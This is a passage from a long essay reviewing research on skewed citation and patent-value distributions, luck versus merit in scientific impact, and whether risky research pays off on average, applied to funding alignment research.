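So few papers reach high counts that Redner couldn't reliably fit a curve to the tail directly. Instead, he ranked the papers and plotted citations against rank on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. The points lay fairly close to a straight line from the top paper down to about the 12,000th, with a slope of −0.48. This implies that the number of papers with x citations falls roughly as 1/x³, since 1 + 1/0.48 is 3.08. The chance of exceeding x citations then falls roughly as 1/x², so α is about 2. If the same line holds across the top 1% of papers, those papers have about 23% of all citations.

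The line covers only the top 1.5% of papers, and Redner found no single function that described the whole range. He also pooled papers from every field. Cancer researchers cite each other far more than mathematicians do, so some of the skew comes from differences between fields.

### Power law or lognormal

Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, ran a stricter test on 2.2 million Scopus articles from 1998 to 2002, counting five years of citations for each. In each of 27 fields, he fitted a power law to the most cited articles and generated 1,000 artificial data sets from the fitted curve. He rejected the power law if fewer than 10% of the artificial sets fitted worse than the real data did.

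The power law did not fit citation counts in 13 fields, including computer science, mathematics, engineering and medicine. In most of these fields, very high counts were rarer than a power law would imply. In the other 14 fields, α ranged from 2.2 to 3.7, meaning thinner tails than Redner's, and the power law usually covered less than 1% of the field's articles. Even in those 14 fields, Brzezinski could seldom show that it fitted better or worse than a lognormal. He considered it the best model only in physics and astronomy.

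Thelwall and Wilson (2014), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, compared how well different curves fit citation counts in each of 20 subjects. For each subject, they took up to 5,000 articles, almost all from 2004, and counted citations about ten years later. In the part of the tail where the power law did best, most comparisons between it and the other curves were ties. That part could be small, as in genetics, where it held 316 of the 5,000 articles, each with at least 118 citations.

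When Thelwall and Wilson included every article with at least one citation, the plain power law fit worse than both the lognormal and a "hooked" power law in all 20 subjects. The hooked version adds a constant to the citation count so that the curve bends at low values and straightens at high ones. It fit better than the lognormal in nine subjects and worse in three, with no clear difference in the rest.

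The best-fitting curve also depends on what one counts. Yun, Ahn and Lee (2018), in *On the Heterogeneous Distributions in Paper Citations*, counted the citations that 42.4 million documents from 1996 to 2016 each gained in a given year, instead of their running totals. No curve dominated when they pooled all fields. Within fields, the lognormal fitted best in 64% of cases with 27 broad fields and in 73% with 309 narrow ones. A likely reason for the difference is that combining many lognormals with different averages can produce something close to a power law.

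Yun and colleagues then divided each document's count by the average for its journal and year of publication. The best fit was now usually a power law with an exponential cut-off, which falls faster than a plain power law at the very top. It fit best in 92% of cases for broad fields and 83% for narrow ones. So researchers can disagree about the shape without either side being wrong, because they are describing different quantities.

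The best evidence that neither a lognormal nor a power law fits the most-cited papers comes from physics. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, counted citations up to July 2008 for 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. The lognormal fit only the papers with fewer than 400 citations, while a power law with α of about 2.15 fit up to 1,000. The 190 papers above 1,000 had more citations than either curve implied, and the gap was widest for the most-cited papers.

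Most of the papers stopped gaining citations after about 15 years, but Golosovsky and Solomon's "runaway" papers were still gaining them steadily after 25. A five-year count like Brzezinski's couldn't have shown this. Redner's 16-year count might have shown it, but the line on his plot stayed fairly straight up to the most cited paper, so it isn't clear that runaways are common outside physics.

Newer work hasn't settled which distribution citations follow. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that no distribution is universal. *StatCite* (2026) shows a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes for statistics papers, as a power law would produce, but a lognormal tail looks much the same. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018), in *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, show this with 150,000 simulated papers whose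 citations follow a lognormal. They fitted a power law to the papers with between 50 and 400 citations. It matched nearly all of the top 1,500, and only the 20 most cited clearly deviated from it.

The fields nearest to alignment have the same general skew. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) examines papers from ten 2017 computer science conferences four years after publication and finds long tails at every one, even though all the papers had passed peer review. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) fits power laws to citations in several parts of AI, with an R² of around 0.8. This fit confirms the skew, but it is a weak test of the distribution's shape because the paper doesn't compare the power law with another distribution.

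### Results larger than any yet seen

Golosovsky and Solomon also fitted both curves to 353,268 papers in the *Physical Review* journals, and the data lay between the two. Their fitted curves imply the following numbers of papers per million.

| Citations | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 6,700 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 or more | 57 | 25 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.4 | 0.007 |

The curves nearly agree at 100 citations. At 1,000 they differ by a factor of two, but in a set of this size that is about 20 papers versus 9, and a few unusual papers could hide the difference. At 10,000 they differ by a factor of about 60. If someone argues that an alignment breakthrough could be ten times as large as anything in the record, we can't tell from the citation data which column to use.

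The choice of curve has much less effect on total citations. Even under the power law in the table, papers with at least 10,000 citations would supply less than 0.1% of the total. When α is about 2, nearly all of the total comes from sizes already observed. An argument that rests on unprecedented results needs a heavier tail than this, or some reason to think that alignment differs from the fields in the data.

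### Papers, scientists and companies

The most-cited 1% of articles have a smaller share of citations in field-by-field data than in Redner's. Brzezinski reports that Albarrán and Ruiz-Castillo studied 3.9 million articles in 22 fields. On average, a power law fit the top 2% of a field's articles, which received 13.5% of its citations. Given the exponents they found, the top 1% would have about 9%.

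| What is counted | Top-1% share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to papers, all fields pooled, after 16 years | about 23% | estimated from Redner |
| Citations to papers within one field | about 9% | estimated from figures in Brzezinski |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 7% | Daniel and Todd |
| Citations to scientists for papers in *Nature*, split between coauthors | 26% | Daniel and Todd |
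| Value of Y Combinator companies | over 80% | Daniel and Todd |

The figure for scientists comes from a simulation in which Daniel drew 100 samples of a million scientists each from the model that Sinatra and colleagues had fitted. On average, the top 1% received 7.2% of the citations. Under an exponential distribution, the borderline case for a heavy tail, they would receive 5.6%. Citations are less skewed across scientists than across papers, partly because each scientist's total combines many papers and partly because the sample leaves out people who published for only a few years.

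The *Nature* figure is much higher, but it covers only scientists with roughly above-average citations of that kind. Daniel and Todd observe that the more selective a group is, the heavier its tail tends to be, and they warn against directly comparing shares from different populations. So before estimating how skewed alignment research is, a funder has to decide whether the relevant group is everyone who tries it or only those who get grants.

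Even allowing for this, value is far more concentrated among companies than citations are among papers. The top 1% of papers receive about 9% of a typical field's citations, while the top 1% of Y Combinator companies account for more than four-fifths of the total value. Karnofsky's comparison of philanthropy with venture capital is much more persuasive if research projects resemble companies than if they resemble papers.

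Market value and citations also measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that companies have more skewed effects on the world. A company can become valuable by taking customers from a rival, and a paper that makes a technology possible may get no more citations than a popular survey.

### Measures closer to value

One way to estimate a paper's influence more accurately is to count only the citations from later papers that needed it. *The backbone of science* (2026) describes using a language model to pick out the sources that each paper builds on. When only those references were counted, the tail of the citation distribution was heavier in every topic except stochastic finance. Removing references at random didn't have this effect. Casual citations to famous papers therefore probably don't create the skew, unless the language model tended to pick famous papers because it recognised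 them.

The value of patents can be estimated in money. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of cases took between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the sample. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports Pakes's 1986 estimates that the top 10% of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half held between 2% and 7%. For comparison, the top 10% of the long-career scientists Daniel and Todd studied had 34% of the citations.

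Nobody observes patent values directly, so some researchers ask inventors for the lowest price at which they would have sold the patent. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) reports a median answer of €300,000. Others look at how long owners keep paying renewal fees, since an owner should stop once the patent is worth less than the fee. *Valuation of patents in emerging economies* (2022) applies this method to Indian patents and estimates that those renewed for a tenth year are worth 34 times as much as those renewed for only five. Both methods are least reliable for the most valuable patents, because inventors have little basis for pricing a unique success, and a renewal shows only that the patent was worth more than the fee.

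*The size distribution of innovations revisited* provides the most important comparison for the long-shot argument. It estimates the tail exponent α, which is lower for heavier tails, at about 3 to 5 for patent citations and about 0.6 to 1 for patent returns. If these estimates are right, value is much more skewed than citations are.

When α is 0.6, a large sample of patents is worth on average only about 2.5 times as much as its most valuable patent, however many patents it contains. The unseen part of the tail would then matter enormously, unlike with citations. This is the strongest evidence here for the first premise. But when α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so past averages are no guide to the next project's value.

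There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to alignment. First, they measure what a patent earned for its owner, while most of the benefit of a good alignment method would go to other people. Second, a patent's earnings depend on market size, product quality and competition as well as on the research. If those factors multiply, earnings can have a very heavy tail even when all the research was equally good and equally safe.

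Scherer and Harhoff argue that governments should judge a technology programme by its few big successes rather than its many failures, and that a programme usually needs to support many projects to be reasonably confident of a big success. They add that the skew is too strong for even a large portfolio to average out the luck. This is good advice about how many projects to back and how to judge them afterwards, but it doesn't show that a funder should choose riskier projects, because it would apply equally to cautious projects with skewed returns.

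### Counting breakthroughs before they happen

Rodríguez Navarro and Brito treat a breakthrough as a paper in the most cited 0.01% worldwide in its field. They chose this cut-off by judgement, but it is consistent with an estimate that fewer than 0.02% of papers are landmarks. Most countries and institutions produce fewer than one breakthrough a year, which is too few to count, so they estimate the expected number from more ordinary papers.

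The method divides the number of an institution's papers in the world's top 1% by the number in the top 10%. If this ratio, e, stays the same at each tenfold step in rarity, an institution with N papers should have N·e⁴ in the top 0.01%, which is four steps from the full set. The world average for e is 0.1, so an average institution should produce one breakthrough per 10,000 papers. An institution with an e of 0.15 should produce about five.

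As a check, Rodríguez Navarro and Brito estimated breakthroughs for the United States and the European Union in four fields. The American figures were between 1.8 and 4.4 times the European ones, which is within the range of the US-to-EU ratio for Nobel Prizes. The Nobel ratio varies a lot from year to year, so this is a loose test.

The estimates can also be fragile, because extrapolating to rare results is hard even with thousands of papers. For European papers in fast-evolving technologies, the expected number of breakthroughs was 0.65 under one fitting method and rose to 1.42 when the fit included one more data point.

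If the method works, it weakens the idea that breakthroughs come from a separate class of gambles. Institutions whose ordinary papers do well would also produce the most breakthroughs. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito go further and conclude that scientific progress depends on the work of most scientists, because one lognormal curve describes both the top papers and the rest.

That conclusion is too strong. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* cautions that a good fit is not evidence of what produced the data, and Golosovsky and Solomon's runaway papers didn't follow the lognormal at all. A strong institution might also run both careful projects and gambles, and get most of its breakthroughs from the gambles. The method can't detect this because it works only for large groups of papers.

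### What the data leave out

All of these data sets cover only projects that produced something, such as a paper, a patent or a company. They leave out projects that ended with nothing to publish, so they understate the skew. If half of all projects never produce a paper, the top 1% of projects are the top 2% of papers. In Albarrán and Ruiz-Castillo's data, the top 2% of papers receive about 13.5% of citations, compared with about 9% for the top 1%.

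This correction helps the first premise, but the missing failures are a much bigger problem for the second premise, that large results come disproportionately from long shots. Wildeford asked for a full count of attempts, which a citation database can't provide.

Citations are also an unreliable guide to the worth of any single paper. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito defend using them to compare countries and large institutions, but say nobody should use them to judge individual papers or researchers. Some discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes were hard to publish and attracted little attention for years. Conversely, the paper that introduced the h-index, a popular measure of a researcher's citations, is very highly cited, although Rodríguez Navarro and Brito consider the index of little use for evaluation.

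Neither citations nor patent returns measure counterfactual impact. If two groups were about to find the same result, the first to publish may collect most of the citations even though it sped up the discovery by only a few months. Citation counts also can't go below zero, so a harmful paper, such as one that persuaded developers to trust a faulty alignment method, might still rank among the most cited in the field.

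The most serious gap is that the records don't show how risky a project looked at the start. Giuri, Mariani and colleagues (2007) surveyed inventors for *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* because, they note, patent documents reveal little about the research that led to an invention. Citation databases have the same limitation. Golosovsky and Solomon picked out 89 physics papers from 1984 that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008 their totals ranged from 40 to 2,254. The most cited paper introduced the embedded-atom method, a way of modelling defects in metals, but its citation history doesn't show whether its authors were taking a gamble or expected the method to work from the start.

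## Whether the most-cited work owes its place to merit or to luck

If research works like the lottery in Daniel and Todd's example, the most-cited papers were no better bets at the start than the rest. But if they were better projects from the start, and a careful person could have noticed, then searching hard for the next such project is worthwhile.

Luck can affect both what researchers discover and which discoveries get recognized. A chemist might test a compound for ordinary reasons and find that it cures a disease. The result is still worth a great deal, but this kind of luck makes large results hard to foresee. Luck in recognition makes citations exaggerate how unequal the results were to begin with. For example, if ten groups publish equally good methods, one might become standard because a few early readers happened to choose it, even though it is worth no more than the other nine.

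### Heavy tails without differences in merit

Multiplied factors, cumulative advantage and plain chance can each produce a heavy tail, even among equally able people doing equally good work.

The factors that multiply to produce a lognormal distribution can be skills or accidents. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, leave out skill. Their investors have equal talent and capital, and all invest in the same business. Each period multiplies their money by a random amount, until the market turns at a random moment. If the business is profitable on average, the distribution of final sums approaches a power law. In a simplified version, everyone's money doubles each year, and after each year there is an even chance that an investor's run ends. Half the investors finish with twice their stake, but one in 512 finishes with at least 1,024 times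 as much as they put in.

In Price's 1976 theory of cumulative advantage, a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to the number it already has. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) describes how copying could cause this. An author cites a few papers at random and copies some of their references. Authors are then about 100 times as likely to copy a paper that appears in 100 reference lists as one that appears in a single list.

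Klebanov and Kuvaeva's model of citations has the same feedback. All papers are equally good, but a paper with more citations has a smaller chance of never getting another. Suppose a paper with c citations has a 2/(c + 3) chance of stopping there. That is two in three for an uncited paper, one in six for a paper with nine citations, and about 2% for a paper with 99. Multiplying the chances of continuing gives the probability of reaching at least n citations:

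P(n or more) = 2 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

In a model where the papers don't differ at all, one paper in three gets at least one citation, one in 66 gets at least ten, and about one in 5,000 gets at least 100. For large n, the share of papers with at least n citations follows a power law with α = 2, close to what Redner found in real data.

Luck could determine which papers are cited most even if existing citations didn't attract new ones. A paper's importance might be a random draw from a skewed distribution, because some phenomena turn out to matter far more than others and nobody knows which until they have done the work.

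A model can produce the citation curve without merit, so we can't tell from the curve's shape whether the most-cited work owes its place to merit or to luck. But this doesn't show that merit was absent in reality, so Klebanov and Kuvaeva go too far in concluding that citation counts seem meaningless as a measure of scientific value. To separate merit from luck, one would want to see the same work released several times to different audiences.

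### The Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, the Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 pop songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants were American, and most were under 25.

The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the group without counts. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column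 with the most popular songs at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal within each of the eight worlds than in the group without counts, and inequality within the worlds was greater in the second run than in the first. Success was also less predictable, since a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts. Salganik and colleagues argue that no amount of information about the songs or the listeners could remove this unpredictability, because the same songs and similar audiences produced different results.

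Quality, measured by a song's downloads in the group without counts, did matter. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, an article for general readers, Watts added that a song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success.

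Some of this variation is ordinary noise. Each world had only about 17 downloads per song in the first run and 21 in the second, so a few people could move a middling song many places in the ranking. The comparison with random halves accounts for this noise, but the ranks of a single song like "Lockdown" are not corrected for it.

Downloads in the worlds also came to track song quality more closely over time. Van de Rijt's reanalysis, *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half with the quality ranking. The table shows the average correlations across the eight worlds. The benchmark is the correlation for downloads by people who couldn't see the download counts.

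| | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Second run | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

He suggests that early visitors missed the best songs because they tried only a few of the 48 unknown ones. Later visitors could use the counts to find songs that other people had liked. The correction was nearly complete in the first run but not in the second, and one world in the second run moved away from the quality ranking.

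An inferior choice stays popular only if the share of new people choosing it is at least as large as the share who chose it before. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would prefer the worse of two options, but 95% of the first people happened to choose it. If later people weigh their own taste and the crowd's choice equally, 55% choose the worse option. This majority is smaller than the first, so the crowd's influence weakens and the better option eventually wins. He found the same pattern in a follow-up to the Music Lab, in which the experimenters swapped the download counts of popular and unpopular songs. In all 20 pairs where the swap favoured the worse song, its lead then shrank.

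### From songs to papers

Scientists have more chances to correct early mistakes than the Music Lab's visitors did. They judge papers over years, know the subject, and can check whether a result holds. But van de Rijt assumes that people can easily find the unpopular option and that popularity doesn't make an option more useful. Neither assumption fits research well. Nobody can read every paper, and a shared data set or test becomes more valuable as more people use it, because they can compare their results. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, with advertising and media coverage, than in their experiment.

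Two accidents served as natural experiments that separated citations from the quality of the work. Simkin recounts that a publisher's template for conference papers included an invented reference to show the correct format. Some authors forgot to delete it, and the nonexistent paper collected 400 citations. Not all of these came from proceedings that used the template, so other authors had probably copied the reference. He also cites a study of 47 retracted articles, which found that 34 of them together received over 500 citations after retraction, and that 92% of those citations treated the work as legitimate.

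In earlier work, Simkin and Roychowdhury traced identical misprints through reference lists and estimated that authors copy about 80% of citations from other papers. This is weaker evidence for luck than it sounds, because authors may copy a reference to a paper they have read and found useful. The invented paper and the retracted ones show that papers can accumulate citations without merit, but not how often this explains a famous paper's count.

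A comparison with prizes suggests that citations reflect merit, but only partly. Only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is missing. But fewer than 1% of all mathematicians are on the list, so Abel winners are about 29 times as likely to appear there as a typical mathematician.

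Early support may matter less in the long run than the first reactions to it suggest. Van de Rijt and colleagues donated to randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects given four donations attracted eight times as many further donations as projects given none. Yet the researchers found no difference in how many projects reached their funding goals.

The main lesson for alignment is that a method with ten times as many citations as another may be only slightly better, or merely earlier. Popularity can affect whether developers adopt a method, but not whether the method controls a dangerous system. The Music Lab experiment also provides no evidence about luck in discovery, because its visitors judged finished songs. Studying that kind of luck requires data on when successes and failures occur over a person's career.

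### A personal factor and a random draw

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, measuring each paper by its citations ten years after publication. They found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last, or any in between, and called this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

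Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers, the pattern stayed the same. The timing therefore reflects when physicists published the most, not when their papers were best.

However, large results were not spread randomly across people. If every paper drew its citations from the same distribution, physicists would differ systematically only in how many papers they wrote, and that didn't fit the data. Sinatra and colleagues therefore fitted the model that Daniel and Todd later used, in which a paper's citations are the product of Q, a lasting personal factor, and p, a random draw from a distribution that everyone shares.

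In the fitted model, log p has a variance of 0.93 and log Q has a variance of 0.21, so the random draw p accounts for about 82% of the variance in log citations between papers. Q still has a large effect on the chance of writing a highly cited paper. By the fitted values, a physicist with a Q of 5 has about a 0.2% chance of reaching 200 citations with any one paper, while a physicist with a Q of 10 has about a 1.6% chance. Doubling Q from 5 to 10 therefore multiplies the chance by more than seven, while doubling the number of papers only doubles the expected number that reach 200 citations.

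*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the model to other creative careers and reported consistent results. Sinatra co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent replication.

#### Ability or reputation

Q may not measure ability. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could partly reflect a scientist's education, institution or field. Simkin proposes that reputation could produce much the same pattern. In his model, all scientists are equally talented, but authors are more likely to copy a reference to someone who already has many citations.

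He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each and looked at the 25 most-cited papers. If citations fell at random, the chance that one scientist had written three of the 25 would be only 0.2%. With reputation in the model, at least one scientist had written three or more in over half of the simulations. He also found a mistake in the curve that Sinatra and colleagues had drawn for purely random impact. Correcting it narrowed the gap between the two models, but the model with Q still fitted better.

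The simulation shows that reputation could explain why some people have several highly cited papers, but it can't test whether Q stays constant over a career, because everyone in it publishes all their papers at once. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 real careers and found that chance could explain the difference in Q for 95% of them. If Q were mostly reputation, it should rise as a scientist becomes better known. Still, some of it may be reputation, in which case a funder who backs people with a high Q is paying partly for citations they would attract anyway.

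### More attempts or bigger ones

If p is a random draw, the best way to get a large result is to make more draws. Suppose a researcher can finish 50 quick projects or ten slow ones in a career, and each has a 1% chance of a major result. The chance of at least one is 39% with the quick projects and 10% with the slow ones. To match the quick projects, each slow one would need about a 5% chance. On this reading, a field should favour able people who finish many projects, and a long shot is worth trying only if its chance of a major result is high enough to make up for all the attempts it displaces.

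More attempts do much less to increase the size of a person's best result. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that a physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best of them to get about 30 citations. Writing another 100 would add about seven. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers would get about 250 citations, and another 100 papers would add more than 50. They conclude that extra papers barely help someone with a low Q, but doubling output improves the best result by a similar proportion for both physicists, only around a fifth or a quarter.

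Quick projects might also be worse. The physicists who published more had a slightly higher Q, so there is no sign that writing more papers lowers the impact of each one. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same person hurried. Someone with a good laboratory may publish both more papers and better ones.

A more basic limitation of the random-impact rule as an argument against long shots is that it describes the order of a scientist's papers, not how risky the projects were. Suppose a physicist writes 49 cautious papers and takes one gamble, at a random point in her career, that becomes her most-cited paper. Her career fits the rule, even though she could have said in advance which project had a chance of being big.

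Sinatra and colleagues describe p as the potential of a project that a scientist picks at random. But p is whatever remains after dividing a paper's citations by Q, so it includes the choice of topic and the risk taken as well as luck. The fit also doesn't show whether people who take more risks get a wider spread of results, because the model gives everyone the same distribution of p, and the main check on this pools the papers of all scientists with the same Q. A lasting talent for picking important problems would raise Q, so backing able people may partly mean backing people who choose problems well.

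### Hot streaks

Later evidence shows that a scientist's high-impact results are not independent of one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. The timing of each person's single best work was still random, but their top works tended to come close together. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance.

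The effect on any one pair of papers is modest. In a career of 50 papers, the top two would be consecutive 4% of the time by chance, and a factor of 1.57 raises this to about 6%. This may be why Sinatra and colleagues saw no rise in average citations before or after each physicist's best paper. Sinatra also co-wrote the hot-streak paper, which presents its finding as a refinement of the random-impact rule.

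The pattern fits a model in which a scientist's typical impact jumps for a few years, called a hot streak, and then falls back. By this measure, 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. Streaks began at random points in a career and most often lasted around four years. Scientists did not publish more during a streak, so the extra impact didn't come from more attempts.

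This weakens the advice to make as many draws as possible. If an unusually good idea or collaboration raises the impact of several papers in a row, a researcher who has found one should stick with it, much as Ngo recommends for a winning idea. Moving to an unrelated project, whether a long shot or a quick one, could end the streak. But Liu and colleagues don't know what causes the streaks. They tested patterns one might expect if a new idea gradually lost its advantage, or if a collaboration built up and then dissolved, and none explained the data on its own.

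Recognition could also explain part of the clustering, since a famous paper may draw readers to whatever else its author published around the same time. The second-best paper was about as likely to come before the best as after it. That doesn't rule out recognition, because a paper published a year before the famous one would still be gaining citations when its author became well known.

Even if streaks reflect real discoveries, citations identify them too late to help choose the next project. Liu and colleagues measured each paper by its citations after ten years, and by then a typical streak has been over for years.

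## Whether risky research earns more on average than cautious research

To tell whether risky projects are a better bet than cautious ones, we need the average result of each, with failures counted as zeros. We can't infer these averages from the skew in citations or from how much luck contributes to it. They are hard to measure because most failed projects never produce a paper. In the closest studies, researchers classify published papers by how unusual they are, compare their citations, and then reason about the failures.

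*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) is the most direct attempt to test whether risky research earns more on average than cautious research. It used 6,455,756 abstracts, published between 1934 and 2008, from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research. The library tags each article with the chemicals it discusses. Foster and colleagues treated any two chemicals tagged in the same article as related, and built a network of these relationships year by year.

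A repeat is a relationship between two chemicals that an earlier article already contained. A new relationship joins two known chemicals that no article had linked before, and a jump involves a chemical new to the network. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of published relationships were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps.

These shares hardly changed, even though the ratio of untried to known relationships rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues infer from this that scientists are passing up opportunities. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, so the ratio could have risen like this even if good opportunities had not become more common.

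Papers containing rarer types of relationship were cited more on average. When one type was ten times less likely than another, papers containing it had 2.26 more citations. Their citation counts also varied more, which Foster and colleagues take as evidence that the rarer types are riskier.

### The break-even success rate

To compare whole projects, Foster and colleagues classified a paper as a "jump" if it introduced at least one new chemical, "new" if it had a new relationship but no new chemical, and a "repeat" otherwise. They then averaged the citations that papers from 1983 to 2002 received in the three years after publication.

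| Type of project | Mean citations if published | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | – |
| New | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat rate |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat rate |

The last column gives the break-even point, counting a project that produces no paper as receiving zero citations. Jumps match repeats in average citations if they succeed 65% as often (8.38/12.90). If 80% of repeat projects led to a paper, 52% of jumps would have to. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, and conclude that repeat projects very probably maximise a scientist's expected citations. Published jumps receive about 50% more citations than published repeats, but this probably isn't enough to make up for the jumps that fail.

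Foster and colleagues published the final version in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015. Its sample has the same scope, more than 6.4 million publications from 1934 to 2008, according to PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015). Knowledge Lab, the group's own research centre, cites the 2015 version for the conclusion that the extra reward doesn't make up for the extra risk. The citation averages and break-even rates above come from the 2013 preprint.

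The calculation assumes that scientists aren't averse to uncertainty, though "extra risk" could suggest that they are. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Evans proposes funding people rather than projects, so that each scientist can spread risk across a portfolio. A portfolio would protect a career from one failure, but if risky projects earn fewer citations on average than cautious ones, a portfolio of risky projects will too. The proposal makes sense for society only if risky work has value that citations don't measure.

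### What would reverse the verdict

The success rate is the weakest part of this argument. Foster and colleagues saw only projects that produced a paper, so their belief that jumps fail too often is a reasonable conjecture. But for any given success rate, their data show how much citations would have to undervalue a risky success, relative to a cautious one, for the risky project to break even.

| Success rate compared with repeat projects | Understatement needed for new projects | Understatement needed for jumps |
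|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| A quarter as high | 3.0 times | 2.6 times |
| A tenth as high | 7.6 times | 6.5 times |

For example, a jump that succeeds a quarter as often as a repeat has to be worth four times as much when it works to match the repeat's average value. Measured by citations, a successful jump is worth 1.54 times as much, so citations would have to understate its relative value by a factor of 2.6.

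An error of that size is plausible. Among patents, financial returns are far more skewed than citations, and the same may be true of papers' value. Suppose a paper's value rises with the square of its citations, and jumps and repeats have the same spread relative to their averages. A published jump is then worth 2.4 times as much as a published repeat, and the break-even success rate falls from 65% to 42%.

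Failed jumps may also produce more than the calculation assumes. A chemist who fails to make a new compound may still learn enough about a known one to publish something. If half of failed jumps ended in an ordinary repeat paper, and every repeat project succeeded, jumps would need a success rate of only 48% to break even. Those papers would count as repeats in the data, so some citations credited to cautious research would come from failed jumps.

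On the other hand, risky projects may take longer. Foster and colleagues mention Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of long unproductive periods in ambitious work. If a jump took 50% longer than a repeat, it would have to succeed 97% as often to earn as many citations per year of work.

The three types are also a doubtful measure of risk. A chemist who slightly alters a known drug introduces a new chemical, but may be confident that the work will succeed. Better-equipped laboratories might also do more jumps, and their papers might be well cited whatever they worked on. The averages therefore don't show what would happen if the same scientist switched from repeats to jumps.

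Foster and colleagues' conclusion is a convincing account of careers that depend on citations, but a much weaker estimate of what risky research is worth, because a moderate error in either the success rate or the value of a success would reverse it.

### Unusual combinations of earlier work

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, used citations to look for unusual papers among 17.9 million from every field. For each pair of journals, they compared how often papers cited the two together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. They called a paper conventional if its median pair was more common than that of most papers, and novel if its most unusual pairs, measured at the 10th percentile, were rarer than chance would produce. A paper could be both. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it was among the 5% most cited eight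 years after publication.

*SciSciNet*, which describes a large open dataset on research, repeats the analysis with somewhat different definitions. For example, it compares papers' ten-year citation counts only within the same broad field and year.

| Type of paper | Hit rate, Uzzi and colleagues | Hit rate, *SciSciNet* |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and novel | 9.11% | 7.32% |
| Conventional only | 5.82% | 4.18% |
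| Novel only | 5.33% | 6.48% |
| Neither | 2.05% | 3.55% |

Uzzi and colleagues emphasise that the best papers combine novelty and conventionality. In their figures, novelty adds 3.3 percentage points to the hit rate whether or not the paper is conventional, and conventionality adds 3.8 points whether or not it is novel. In the repeat analysis, novelty still adds about three points, but conventionality adds less than one, so the benefit of a few unusual pairs held up better. But the papers with the highest hit rate in both analyses were those that added something unusual to familiar work, and such papers are hardly long shots.

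Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter measure. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave a pair more weight if its two journals had rarely been cited alongside the same other journals. Of the 2001 articles they analysed, 89% had no new pairs. They called the top 1% in each field highly novel, and tracked citations for 14 years.

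Highly novel papers averaged about 12% more citations than comparable papers with no new pairs. Their odds of being among the most-cited 10% of papers were about 18% higher, and so were their odds of being among the least-cited 10%. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 49% higher. Wang and colleagues give these increases in odds as 17% and 40%, but they read the coefficients of a logistic model directly as percentages. Converting the coefficients to odds ratios gives the larger figures.

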